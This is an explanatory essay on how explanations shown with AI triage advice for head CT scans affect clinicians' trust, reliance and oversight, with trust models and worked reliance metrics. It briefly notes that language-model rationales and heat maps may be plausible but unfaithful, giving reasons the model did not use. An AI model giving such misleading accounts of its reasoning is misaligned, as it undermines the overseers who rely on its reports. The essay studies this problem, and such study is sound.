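# How explanations affect trust in AI decision support under human oversight

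## AI advice, human oversight and explanations

AI decision support is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person, who then makes or approves the final decision. Hospitals and banks use it but keep a person in charge, largely because the software is sometimes wrong and someone has to answer for the result. Human oversight means that this person can check, reject or override the system's advice. Many systems also display an explanation with the advice, which is information meant to convey why the system gave it. An explanation may change how much people trust a system and whether they follow its advice, but it can affect one without the other.

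One example is a head scan after an accident. Bleeding inside the skull can require emergency surgery, and doctors usually look for it with computed tomography (CT), which produces X-ray images of the head in slices. *Computational Approaches for Acute Traumatic Brain Injury Image Recognition* (Lin and Yuh, 2022) puts the number of head CT scans in the United States at over 20 million a year. Fresh blood appears on them as a bright region, but so do other things. Lin and Yuh show streaks, caused by the imaging itself, that a simple algorithm labelled as blood. *Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage for Trauma Patients* (2024) notes that the large veins along the back of the skull have a texture close to that of a bleed.

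Suppose a 70-year-old woman has fallen at home and hit her head. Software analyses her scan and flags a possible bleed. An emergency doctor looks at the same scan and decides whether to call a neurosurgeon or send her home.

AI triage software is in use. Hall (2025), in *FDA Clears AI-Powered CT Triage Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared a program that analyses a head CT in about six seconds. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, distinguish triage software from detection and diagnosis software. Triage software alerts clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting but does not mark any location on the image, whereas detection and diagnosis software reports where a finding is and its characteristics. According to the FDA's *Product Classification*, triage software provides only the alert and the priority from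 its image analysis, so by design its user gets no explanation.

### Adviser, supervisor, peer

The doctor in the example receives advice from the AI and decides. This is one of three arrangements that Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *As Confidence Aligns*. In the other two, the AI makes decisions under human supervision or acts as the human's peer.

When the AI acts as an adviser, the doctor has to read the scan well enough to form an opinion without the software, then weigh that opinion against the AI's flag. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, consider this arrangement unsuitable where people are much less accurate than the AI. Its typical risk is that the person abandons a sound judgement because the AI's output contradicts it.

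If the human were a supervisor, the software would decide which patients need a surgeon, and a doctor would step in only when something looked wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of driverless taxis, where remote staff help with unusual situations. The supervisor needs a different skill, that of noticing one bad decision among many ordinary ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the job into monitoring, which means looking for signs that something is wrong, and intervention, which requires the opportunity, ability and resources to stop, override or modify what the system does. A doctor who spots the mistake after the patient has gone home has monitored successfully but may be unable to intervene. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds that, besides causal power over the outcome and access to the relevant knowledge, the overseer needs self-control and must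 want to do the job properly.

As peers with equal status, the doctor and the software would each reach a judgement, and a rule would combine them, e.g., by adopting the one with higher confidence. This requires the doctor to estimate their own certainty accurately. If a doctor is always 95% sure, the rule will select their judgement over the software's even in cases they get wrong.

Most of the medical systems at issue formally only give advice, and a doctor decides each case. But a doctor who approves a hundred results in an hour, spending a few seconds on each, works more like a supervisor watching for anomalies. Human oversight covers both situations, and the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed for it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

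### When the advice is right and when it is wrong

The software's advice is either right or wrong, and the doctor either accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | The doctor accepts the advice | The doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | The software flags a real bleed and the doctor calls the surgeon | The software flags a real bleed and the doctor dismisses it as a streak (under-reliance) |
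| **The advice is wrong** | The software flags a vein and the doctor treats it as a bleed (over-reliance) | The software flags a vein and the doctor recognises the vein |

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The distinction is older than present-day AI. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley wrote about the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation, terms that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) equates with over-reliance and under-reliance.

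When the software doesn't flag a scan, that is also advice. If it misses a thin bleed and the doctor, reassured, misses it too, the doctor has followed wrong advice. The consequences are worse than in the table, because the patient may go home with blood pressing on her brain. Triage software can also cause less obvious harm through delay. Lin and Yuh warn that a scan with a subtle bleed may drop to the bottom of the reading queue.

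The table fits a yes-or-no question best. If the software also names the type of bleed, a doctor can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one. A more basic problem is that the doctor does not know, when deciding, which row of the table the case belongs to. Surgery or a follow-up scan may reveal this later.

Automation bias is a tendency that produces individual cases of over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues that describes the mechanism in more detail. In that definition, people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They stop looking for other evidence early or never start.

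In *Automation*, a report to NASA on decision aids in simulated flight and other settings, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error people make when using automated aids. An omission error occurs when people fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it, as when a doctor misses a bleed that the aid did not flag. A commission error occurs when people follow an automated directive without verifying it or despite contrary indications, as when a doctor calls the surgeon about a vein the aid flagged as a bleed, without looking at the neighbouring slices of the scan.

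A wrong decision does not by itself prove automation bias. A doctor may examine the flagged region closely, compare it with the slices above and below, and still mistake the vein for a bleed. This is over-reliance by the table's definition, but the doctor did not skip the check. The difference matters in practice because a reminder to look again might help a hurried doctor but would do little for one who cannot tell a vein from a bleed.

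The same literature often discusses two related phenomena, anchoring and complacency. Anchoring, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Stuck on Suggestions*, is the disproportionate weight that people give to the first piece of information they receive. For example, if the software estimates the volume of a bleed at 40 millilitres, a doctor who would otherwise have said 20 may settle on 30. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, as when a doctor with six patients waiting no longer opens the unflagged scans promptly. The same review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part.

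### What an explanation would display

Most explanations shown to doctors are local, meaning they explain the model's advice on a single scan. Global explanations describe how the model works in general.

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the result. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) describes two common methods. LIME hides parts of the image in different combinations, records how the output changes, and fits a simpler model that approximates the original around this case. SHAP, which borrows from cooperative game theory, estimates what each input adds across different combinations of the other inputs. Suppose the software estimates a 10% chance of a bleed without the bright patch on the scan or the note that the patient takes blood thinners, 60% with the patch alone, 16% with the note alone, and 80% with both. The patch adds 50 points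 if it is added first and 64 if it is added second, an average of 57. The note adds 6 or 20, an average of 13. These shares add up to the 70-point rise from 10% to 80%, and the doctor would see a short list: bright patch +57, blood thinners +13.

A heat map colours the scan. Grad-CAM, a common technique, works backwards from the prediction to estimate which regions contributed most to it, and produces a rather coarse overlay. On a brain scan, a warm colour might cover a crescent along the brain's surface, the typical shape of a subdural haematoma (a collection of blood under the brain's tough outer membrane). *An Explainable Multi-Model Ensemble for Brain Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification* presents such maps for five types of bleed.

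An annotation is simpler and marks the suspected blood with an arrow, a box or an outline. Lin and Yuh think this partly makes up for the opacity of these systems, because clinicians can inspect the marked spot for themselves. This is useful, but an arrow looks the same whether it points to a bleed or to a vein, and doctors mostly have to work out for themselves what in the image led to the flag.

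The screen could also show similar past cases. One system that Lin and Yuh describe shows a graph of the probability of each type of bleed in each slice of the scan, coloured arrows, a heat map, and the training images most relevant to the prediction. The doctor could compare the patient's scan with those images and judge whether the resemblance is convincing. Some models go further and base the prediction itself on similarity to prototypes, which are typical images that the model has learned for each diagnosis. Either way, the value of the comparison depends on how well the cases match the patient. Scans from young men after road accidents, for example, may be a poor guide to a 70-year-old woman who fell at home.

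A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different for the advice to change. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), any altered image that changes the classification qualifies in principle, but a good one stays as close as possible to the original. The doctor might see the same slice twice, once as it is and once with the crescent darkened to the grey of ordinary brain tissue, which makes the flag disappear. If removing only a streak made the flag disappear, the doctor would have reason to doubt it. On a clear scan, a heat map has no bleed to highlight, but a counterfactual can still show what sort of bright region would have triggered a warning.

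A global description explains the model's general logic, e.g., that its output depends mostly on brightness and shape and very little on age, and is the same for every patient. US labelling rules for detection software in the eCFR require related information, though more about the software's limits than its logic. This includes the intended patient population, compatible scanners, performance in subgroups, and situations in which the device may fail, such as poor image quality. A doctor who has read that the software does badly on blurred scans can give less weight to a flag on one, but the description cannot show whether that particular flag is right.

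Finally, a language model can write a rationale in ordinary prose, such as "Bright crescent-shaped collection along the left side of the brain, consistent with an acute subdural haematoma; risk increased by anticoagulant medication." This resembles what a colleague would write, and a doctor can check each statement against the scan and the patient's record. According to the radiology review, however, such text may be a rationalisation after the fact, giving plausible reasons that the model did not use to reach its answer.

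The same doubt applies, to varying degrees, to the other kinds of explanation. A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the output, while a plausible one matches what a clinician would expect. A heat map over a metal clip would be faithful but implausible if the clip caused the software to flag the image, and the doctor would learn something important from it. A map that neatly covers the crescent when the software responded to something else is more troublesome, because it looks just like a faithful one.

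### Confidence scores

Many systems show a number with their advice, such as "bleed, 80%". Li and colleagues explain that this number is the model's estimate of the probability that its prediction is correct. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions with that score will be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident. The radiology review adds that a prediction with a high probability can still be wrong, and that separate methods can estimate how reliable the number is, such as comparing the predictions of several independently trained models.

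Researchers differ on whether such a score counts as an explanation. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, include confidence as one of five categories of explanation, along with local, global, counterfactual and example-based explanations. The radiology review treats uncertainty as a complement to explanation, because it concerns how far to rely on a prediction, not why the model made it. This narrower usage is more helpful here, because a score gives the doctor nothing to compare with the image. A real bleed and a misread vein can both receive a score of 80%. The score may still be very useful, for instance in deciding which scans should get a second reader.

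### The hope behind explanations

The doctor cannot see directly whether the advice is right, but an explanation might provide a clue. If a heat map highlights the large vein at the back of the skull, a doctor who knows the anatomy has grounds to reject the flag. If it highlights a crescent at the brain's surface, the doctor has grounds to make the call. Spillner and colleagues describe explanations as one way to help users decide when to follow a suggestion and when to reject it. The goal is to help the doctor tell right flags from wrong ones, because an explanation that only made the doctor more inclined to accept every flag would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

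For an explanation to help a doctor catch wrong advice, it has to look different when the advice is wrong, or at least contain something that a careful reader could catch. The doctor has to know enough about head CT to catch it and have time to look. They then have to act on what they have seen, which may mean overruling software that has been right in recent cases.

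## The three layers of trust

In the everyday sense, a doctor trusts software when they hesitate to overrule it because it has been right all week. But people also use "trust" to mean a general liking for new technology, confidence in the hospital's choice of supplier, or accepting the software's flag because six patients are waiting. An explanation could affect some of these and not others.

### Two definitions

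*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people who work together as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This willingness rests on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so a doctor who carefully checks every flag against the scan is hardly vulnerable to the software and, on this definition, has little need to trust it.

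A person may be willing to take a risk on someone without ever doing so, as when a manager is willing to hand an important client to an employee but never does. Mayer and colleagues call the act of taking the risk "risk taking in relationship" and propose that it happens when a person's trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation.

Some people trust more readily than others, a trait Mayer and colleagues call propensity. Trust also depends on how much ability, benevolence and integrity the other party seems to have. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. Someone can seem to have two of these qualities but lack the third. For example, an employee may think a senior colleague is brilliant and honest but still not confess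 a mistake to them, because the colleague has no attachment to the employee and might put the company first.

Ability applies easily to software, but benevolence and integrity do not. Mayer and colleagues define trust only for parties that seem to act with a will of their own. In their example, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. A strict reader could say that the doctor likewise takes a risk on the software without trusting it.

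Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They replace ability, integrity and benevolence with performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, so people can judge a machine by its designers' intentions even though it has none of its own. The software's record on past scans is information about performance, and a heat map is meant to give information about process.

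Trust in a machine differs from trust in a colleague. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator but was actually the same automatic controller. How participants thought others saw them affected whether they delegated to the supposed human, but not whether they delegated to the machine. Trust was more closely tied to delegation when participants knew their partner was a machine. One possible reason is that people share responsibility with a human partner but feel they keep all of it with a machine, as the doctor does under human oversight.

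Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, which is close to an intention, whereas Lee and See define it as an attitude. In Lee and See's account, beliefs lead to an attitude, then to an intention, then to behaviour. For example, a doctor believes that the software catches most bleeds, expects it to help, intends to consult it, and follows its flag. A lack of time or the effort of opening the program can interfere along the way. Lee and See warn that if trust were defined as the behaviour, the effects of workload and self-confidence would be mistaken for effects of trust. Both definitions separate trust from reliance, the act of following the advice.

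### Hoff and Bashir's model

*Trust in automation* (2015), a review by Hoff and Bashir, covers 127 studies from 2002 to 2013. In each study, people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and the researchers related trust, or a behaviour connected with it, to another variable. Hoff and Bashir sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers, which they called dispositional, situational and learned trust. According to *Trust in automated vehicles*, Marsh and Dibben had already proposed the same layers.

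The table shows the model with the factors that *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) lists. It divides learned trust as *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* does, and *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* adds fatigue and reputation.

| Layer | What it depends on | The doctor with the head scan |
|---|---|---|
| **Dispositional trust**, a lasting tendency to trust automation, whatever the system | Culture, age, gender, personality | Has always been wary of software that makes judgements |
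| **Situational trust**, which depends on the circumstances of use | Around the person: task difficulty, workload, risk. Within the person: self-confidence, expertise in the field, mood, fatigue | Is readier to believe a flag at four in the morning, on a blurred scan |
| **Initial learned trust**, based on what the person knows of this system before using it | Reputation, past experience | Has heard from a colleague that the software is good at thin bleeds |
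| **Dynamic learned trust**, revised during use | How the system performs | Has seen it flag the same harmless vein three times this week |

Dispositional trust adapts Mayer and colleagues' idea of propensity to trust but applies only to automation, so a doctor may trust people and be suspicious of machines. The layers also affect one another. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), which Hoff's co-author helped write, argues that if trust has layers, performance feedback cannot be the only thing that changes it. Two doctors may see the same wrong flag and draw different conclusions, because one expected it and the other was too rushed to think much about it.

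In this model, an explanation is a design feature, not a separate layer of trust. *CHAI-T* reports that such features matter to trust only as far as people think they affect performance. A heat map would then raise a doctor's trust only if it made the software seem more accurate. This view may be too narrow, since Lee and See treat understanding how a system works as a separate basis for trust.

### How an explanation could reach each layer

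Dispositional trust is the hardest layer for explanations to change. Lee and See describe a person's general readiness to trust as an expectation built up from many different experiences, and seeing a heat map on one scan adds very little to that history. Years of working with systems that explained themselves well, or badly, might shift it. The tendency is lasting but not fixed, as scores on Rotter's questionnaire about trust in other people, which Lee and See cite, correlated at 0.56 when taken seven months apart. In the short run, dispositional trust probably affects how people read explanations rather than the other way around, because a wary doctor and an enthusiastic one will read the same explanation differently.

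An explanation can change situational trust within seconds, and the effect may fade when the case is over. This doesn't require the doctor to learn anything lasting about the software. An arrow that shows the doctor where to look makes the task easier, while a paragraph of text adds to the workload because it takes time to read. An explanation can also change the doctor's self-confidence. A doctor who saw nothing on the scan may start to doubt their own eyes after seeing a neat outline around a faint crescent.

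An explanation given in training, a manual or a demonstration can shape the doctor's initial learned trust before they open a case. A global description of the model is most likely to affect trust at this stage, because the doctor has little else to go on. In a study by Muir and Moray that Lee and See discuss, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with a high level of faith in it, so a good introduction can produce a lot of trust before there is any record to support it. Muir had instead expected trust in automation to begin with observed performance and end in something like faith, as trust between people often does.

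Dynamic learned trust changes over weeks of use, as each explanation adds a small piece of evidence. The doctor compares the marked region with the scan and, when available, with what surgery or a later scan shows. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that operators form a good impression of a system when they see it work as someone explained it to them. But if the software's explanations keep pointing to the wrong place, trust should fall, even if most of the flags are right.

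This route matters most when the software makes errors. Lee and See write that trust tends to be fragile when it rests on one basis alone, such as a run of correct answers. A doctor who knows only that the software was wrong twice today may stop believing it altogether, but if she has seen that both errors involved the large vein at the back of the skull, she can discount flags there and keep using the rest. Fike and colleagues add that people sometimes blame a failure on temporary circumstances, which slows any change in their behaviour. An explanation that excused every error would make this worse.

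### Reasons and feelings

Cognition-based trust rests on reasons, such as a known error rate, while affect-based trust rests on feeling, such as ease with a familiar program. Lee and See describe three processes behind trust. People may weigh evidence analytically, judge by category or hearsay (as when a doctor trusts a program because it comes from a well-known firm), or respond emotionally. Lee and See think emotion affects the weighing of evidence more than the reverse. They quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sounds and the colour of its fire. The operator felt uncomfortable once computers had taken these away, but did not complain that the computers were inaccurate.

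Feelings and reasons occur in every layer. General unease about AI is dispositional, a bad mood is situational, and irritation after a false alarm is learned. An explanation can affect trust through feelings or reasons. One doctor may check each statement in a written rationale against the scan and find a reason to accept or reject the flag. Another may be reassured because the text sounds like a competent colleague. Both might give the software the same score on a questionnaire, but only the doctor who checked is likely to notice when the text is wrong.

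### The system and the single output

Asking doctors whether they trust the software leaves out what they are trusting it to do. Mayer and colleagues make this point about people, whose ability in one task may not extend to another. For automation, Lee and See use the term specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it differs between parts of a system, and high temporal specificity when it changes with the system's capability from moment to moment.

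Suppose flags for large bleeds are right 95% of the time and flags for thin ones 60% of the time. A doctor who assumes every flag is about 80% likely to be right may be roughly correct on average, but will doubt the flags for large bleeds too much and those for thin ones too little. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, where large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. They distinguish it from poor calibration, where overall trust is higher or lower than the system's capability warrants.

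Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe trust as a broad impression of a system, while reliance involves telling one case from another. An explanation of a single scan may move the two in opposite directions. A doctor who sees that a heat map highlights a vein may reject the software's flag yet think better of the software, because the map made the error easy to see. A questionnaire about the system at the end of the day would record the improved opinion but not the rejected flag.

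### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the doctor's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the software, or of the people and procedures behind it, whatever the doctor thinks of it. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, Starke, Gille and colleagues (2025) call trust warranted when the AI's trustworthiness causes it, as Jacovi and colleagues did in 2021. They call distrust unwarranted when someone withholds trust despite having good grounds for it.

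Warranted trust is stricter than calibrated trust because the software's trustworthiness must cause the trust. Imagine two doctors whose trust is exactly as high as the software deserves. One has compared fifty of its flags with the radiologists' final reports, and the other likes the crisp display. If an update made the software worse but left the display unchanged, only the doctor who compares flags with reports would lose trust. Only that doctor's trust is warranted, even though both doctors are well calibrated today, because it depends on how well the software works.

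An explanation can support warranted trust if it shows a doctor something that bears on whether the advice is right, but it can also raise trust without doing so. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations may produce misplaced confidence. A design team that measured only whether explanations increased trust could not tell warranted trust from misplaced trust.

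### The night shift

A doctor who openly dislikes AI might still follow every flag when the software flags one scan after another on a crowded night shift.

The model can easily explain this by saying that a heavy workload raised situational trust enough to outweigh low dispositional trust. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* illustrates situational trust with a similar case, an operator who relies on automation more when overwhelmed, and *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* even defines situational trust as trusting behaviour. But if the extra reliance is itself proof of trust, nobody could ever rely on a system without trusting it. Hoff and Bashir's review included studies that measured a behaviour instead of trust, so the evidence behind the model does not settle whether the extra reliance reflects trust.

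On Mayer and colleagues' account, the doctor may not trust the software at all. They note that people cooperate with colleagues they distrust when they have no alternative, or when someone else will punish bad conduct. The doctor has no time to study every scan and may know that a radiologist will read them all again in the morning. Raees and Papangelis also accept that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly.

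One could ask the doctor whether a flag is more likely to be right on a busy night. If the doctor says yes, perhaps because they are tired and no longer sure of their own reading, their attitude has changed. If they say no, the workload has changed only their behavior. An explanation might help a doctor who has lost confidence in their own reading, but a doctor with no time for the scan probably has no time for the explanation either.

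The stakes matter too, since a missed bleed can do far more harm than an unnecessary call to a surgeon. If people act on trust only when it exceeds the perceived risk, as Mayer and colleagues propose, a doctor whose modest trust in the software stayed the same all night might follow its flags and still check every scan it did not flag. An observer could not infer the doctor's level of trust from either habit alone.

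### Trust in the hospital

Another doctor has no opinion of the software. The hospital bought it, the hospital is careful about such things, and that is enough.

This fits the model less well. It is not dispositional trust, because the doctor might refuse to use the same program at home. The closest layer is initial learned trust, with the hospital's choice serving as a kind of reputation, but the doctor's knowledge is about the hospital rather than the program. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the profession's education and regulation rather than anything a particular engineer has done. They also report that trust in a supervisor and trust in an organisation depend on different things.

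Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues (2025) write in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* that trust in AI within an institution depends on the trustworthiness of those who deploy and manage it. They draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that people come to trust a system through its "flesh-and-blood" representatives. For a doctor, such a representative may be the head of radiology who introduced the software at a staff meeting. Benevolence and integrity are easier to attribute to such a person than to a program.

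Such trust can be warranted if the hospital tested the software on its own patients before buying it. But the doctor may suddenly lose trust in the software after learning that the hospital took the cheapest offer and tested nothing, even though the software's flags have not changed. A heat map on tonight's scan has almost no effect on this kind of trust, whereas a page describing how the hospital tested the software and what went wrong could affect it a great deal.

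### Does expertise belong to the person or the situation?

*CHAI-T* places expertise in the field under situational trust, among a person's more transient characteristics, such as self-confidence and mood. This seems odd at first, because a radiologist's expertise takes years to build and doesn't fade within days.

The placement makes more sense if expertise is a relation between a person and a task. The radiologist is an expert on a head CT but close to a beginner with a photograph of a rash. The same person is less able to judge the software's advice on the rash and needs to depend on it more. A lasting tendency to trust AI would carry over from one task to the other.

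Experience with AI is distinct from expertise but can easily be mistaken for it. According to *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), Hoff and Bashir treat expertise as a situational factor and prior experience as a learned one. Knowing what a thin bleed looks like would be situational, and knowing that this program tends to miss thin bleeds would be learned. Familiarity with automation in general may also affect trust. Lee and See cite a study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did, and they treat this difference as a matter of occupational culture. A comparison between radiologists and emergency doctors therefore involves several differences at once. If the radiologists trust the software less, it may be because they are better at spotting its errors, have used worse software in the past,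 or belong to a profession that is wary of being replaced.

### Other ways to divide trust

Some researchers leave out the situational layer. *More Than a Feeling*, a study of trust in robots, uses Kraus's division into the propensity to trust automation, initial learned trust and dynamic learned trust. These follow one another in time, from before a person meets the system to when they are using it. Under this division, workload is an outside influence on trust or behaviour, which makes the night shift easier to describe. However, the division has no obvious place for a doctor who has had the same experience of the software with clear and blurred scans, but trusts it only with the clear ones.

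Holland and Stocks, whose work Mattioli and Pelillo summarise, divide patients' trust into reliance, specific trust and general trust. They use "reliance" to mean an everyday expectation of competence, not the behaviour of following advice. For example, a patient relies on a hospital to label her blood sample correctly. Specific trust arises when she is more vulnerable and the right treatment is uncertain, so she has to believe that the doctor will consider her individual needs. General trust is an unconditional sense of safety in situations of deep vulnerability.

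This distinction shows that trust can differ in kind as well as in amount, which the three layers do not capture. Goisauf and colleagues cite a similar distinction by the philosopher Annette Baier, between relying on someone's competence and depending on their goodwill. The software can be competent, but it has no goodwill towards the 70-year-old woman on the scanner table. Even a doctor who trusts it completely by Hoff and Bashir's standards may only be relying on it in Holland and Stocks's sense. An explanation can then only show whether the software is competent in this case, even if it sounds like a caring colleague.

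Mattioli and Pelillo divide trust by who holds it. Patients need to trust their doctors to interpret the AI's output responsibly, doctors need to trust the tool, and institutions need to trust that they can introduce it without lowering ethical and professional standards. Hoff and Bashir's model describes one person using one system, so it covers only the doctor. The woman who fell at home may never learn that software analyzed her scan, but she trusts the doctor to have looked at it. Her trust was misplaced if the doctor approved the result in three seconds, even if the software was right.

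In some uses, no doctor is involved. Starke and colleagues discuss a program for chest X-rays that writes the final report when it finds nothing wrong and sends the remaining images to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, it had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. This means it would wrongly clear about two of every 1,000 abnormal images and correctly clear about 364 of every 1,000 normal ones. No clinician sees the images it clears, so disposition, workload and experience can't matter there, and nobody reads an explanation. The hospital decides whether to accept two missed cases per 1,000 abnormal images, and patients have to trust it to decide well.

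## Reported trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

When a doctor sees the software's advice, researchers can ask how much she trusts it or record what she does with it, but neither measure shows whether she decided well. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many studies have treated the two measures as interchangeable.

### Trust questionnaires

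In a trust questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with a list of statements, often on a scale from 1 to 7. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". The answers were highly consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is the maximum). This suggests that the four statements measure something in common, but it doesn't show what that is. The statement about best interests, for instance, concerns benevolence rather than ability.

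Researchers can also measure trust with longer scales, such as the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that McGrath and colleagues validated this scale for present-day AI and produced a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. The review adds that a high or low score alone is not enough to show good judgement.

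Researchers also disagree about what questionnaire answers mean. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, correlates participants' "subjective trust" with how often they agreed with the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same correlation but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance". Both terms describe the same answers on the same scale, but "reliance" suggests something much closer to behaviour, whereas "trust" suggests an attitude.

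### Counting decisions

The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the advice, whether or not the advice is right. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer. Researchers can calculate the switch rate only with a two-step workflow, where the user records a decision, sees the advice and may then revise. In a one-step workflow, the user sees the advice before deciding, so there is no initial decision to compare with the final one.

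The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the user follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the user rejects. Raees and Papangelis give formulas that instead divide both counts by the number of cases in which the user first disagreed with the AI, so an over-reliance rate of 30% in one study may not be comparable with 30% in another.

The error recovery rate is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the user rejects it and gives the right answer. In a yes-or-no task, this is 100% minus the over-reliance rate, because a doctor who rejects a wrong "bleed" must give the right answer, "no bleed". With more than two possible answers, the rate can be lower than that, because a user who rejects the wrong advice may choose another wrong answer.

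### A hundred scans

Suppose a doctor reads 100 head scans with yes-or-no advice that is right for 80 of them. Without explanations, she accepts 60 of the 80 right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 72 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. The last column shows what would happen if she accepted every recommendation.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | Accepting everything |
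|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 68% | 86% | 100% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 72% | 78% | 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | 25% (20 of 80) | 10% (8 of 80) | 0% |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% (8 of 20) | 70% (14 of 20) | 100% |
| Error recovery rate | 60% (12 of 20) | 30% (6 of 20) | 0% |

A company that measured only agreement would report a rise of 18 points, and one that measured accuracy would report a rise of 6 points. Both would appear to be improvements, but the doctor now catches half as many of the software's mistakes, which is a problem for a hospital that employs her to catch them. The figures don't show whether her trust score rose, fell or stayed the same, and the switch rate can't be calculated because nobody recorded her first answers.

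The doctor's final decisions are less accurate than the software's recommendations in both conditions. Without explanations, she corrects 12 errors but overrules 20 correct recommendations, a net loss of 8 correct decisions. With explanations, she corrects 6 errors and overrules 8 correct recommendations, a net loss of 2. The loss is smaller with explanations largely because she overrules the software less often, 14 times instead of 32.

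The explanations led her to accept 18 more recommendations. If she still accepted everything she had accepted before, 12 of these 18 were right (67%). Of the 32 she had rejected without explanations, 20 were right (63%), so she could have expected to do almost as well by picking 18 of the 32 at random.

Accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight. The explanations prevented 12 wrongful rejections and added 6 wrongful acceptances, so they did net harm if a wrongful acceptance is more than twice as harmful as a wrongful rejection. That could easily be the case if most of the accepted errors are missed bleeds.

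### What the first answer adds

If the doctor and the software make the same mistake independently, the final decision is wrong and matches the advice. The over-reliance rate counts this against her, though the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for a first answer and count only the cases where it differs from the advice. They define two ratios for a set of cases *i*:

RAIR (relative AI reliance) = Σ CAIRᵢ / Σ CAᵢ

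RSR (relative self-reliance) = Σ CSRᵢ / Σ IAᵢ

CAᵢ is 1 when the user's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and CAIRᵢ is 1 when the user also changed to the right answer. IAᵢ is 1 when the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and CSRᵢ is 1 when the user also kept the right answer. All four are otherwise 0. RAIR is therefore the share of wrong first answers that the user corrected when the advice was right, and RSR is the share of right first answers that the user kept when the advice was wrong. Ideally, both would be 1.

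The table of 100 scans isn't enough to calculate either ratio, but adding the doctor's first answers shows how they work. Suppose that, before seeing any advice, she would be right on 50 of the 80 scans the software gets right and on 14 of the 20 it gets wrong. Suppose also that she never changes an answer the software agrees with.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
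| RAIR | 33% (10 of 30) | 73% (22 of 30) |
| RSR | 86% (12 of 14) | 43% (6 of 14) |
| Switch rate | 27% (12 of 44) | 68% (30 of 44) |

Without explanations, she accepted 8 wrong recommendations. Six matched errors she would have made anyway, and in the other 2 cases she changed a right answer to a wrong one. With explanations, she made that change 8 times. The same table would give different ratios if her first answers had been different. For example, if she had been right at first on all 20 scans with wrong advice, her RSR without explanations would be only 60%.

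Schemmer and colleagues used these ratios in an online experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw the AI's classification and could then revise their own. Half of the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the AI, highlighted with LIME. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on only half.

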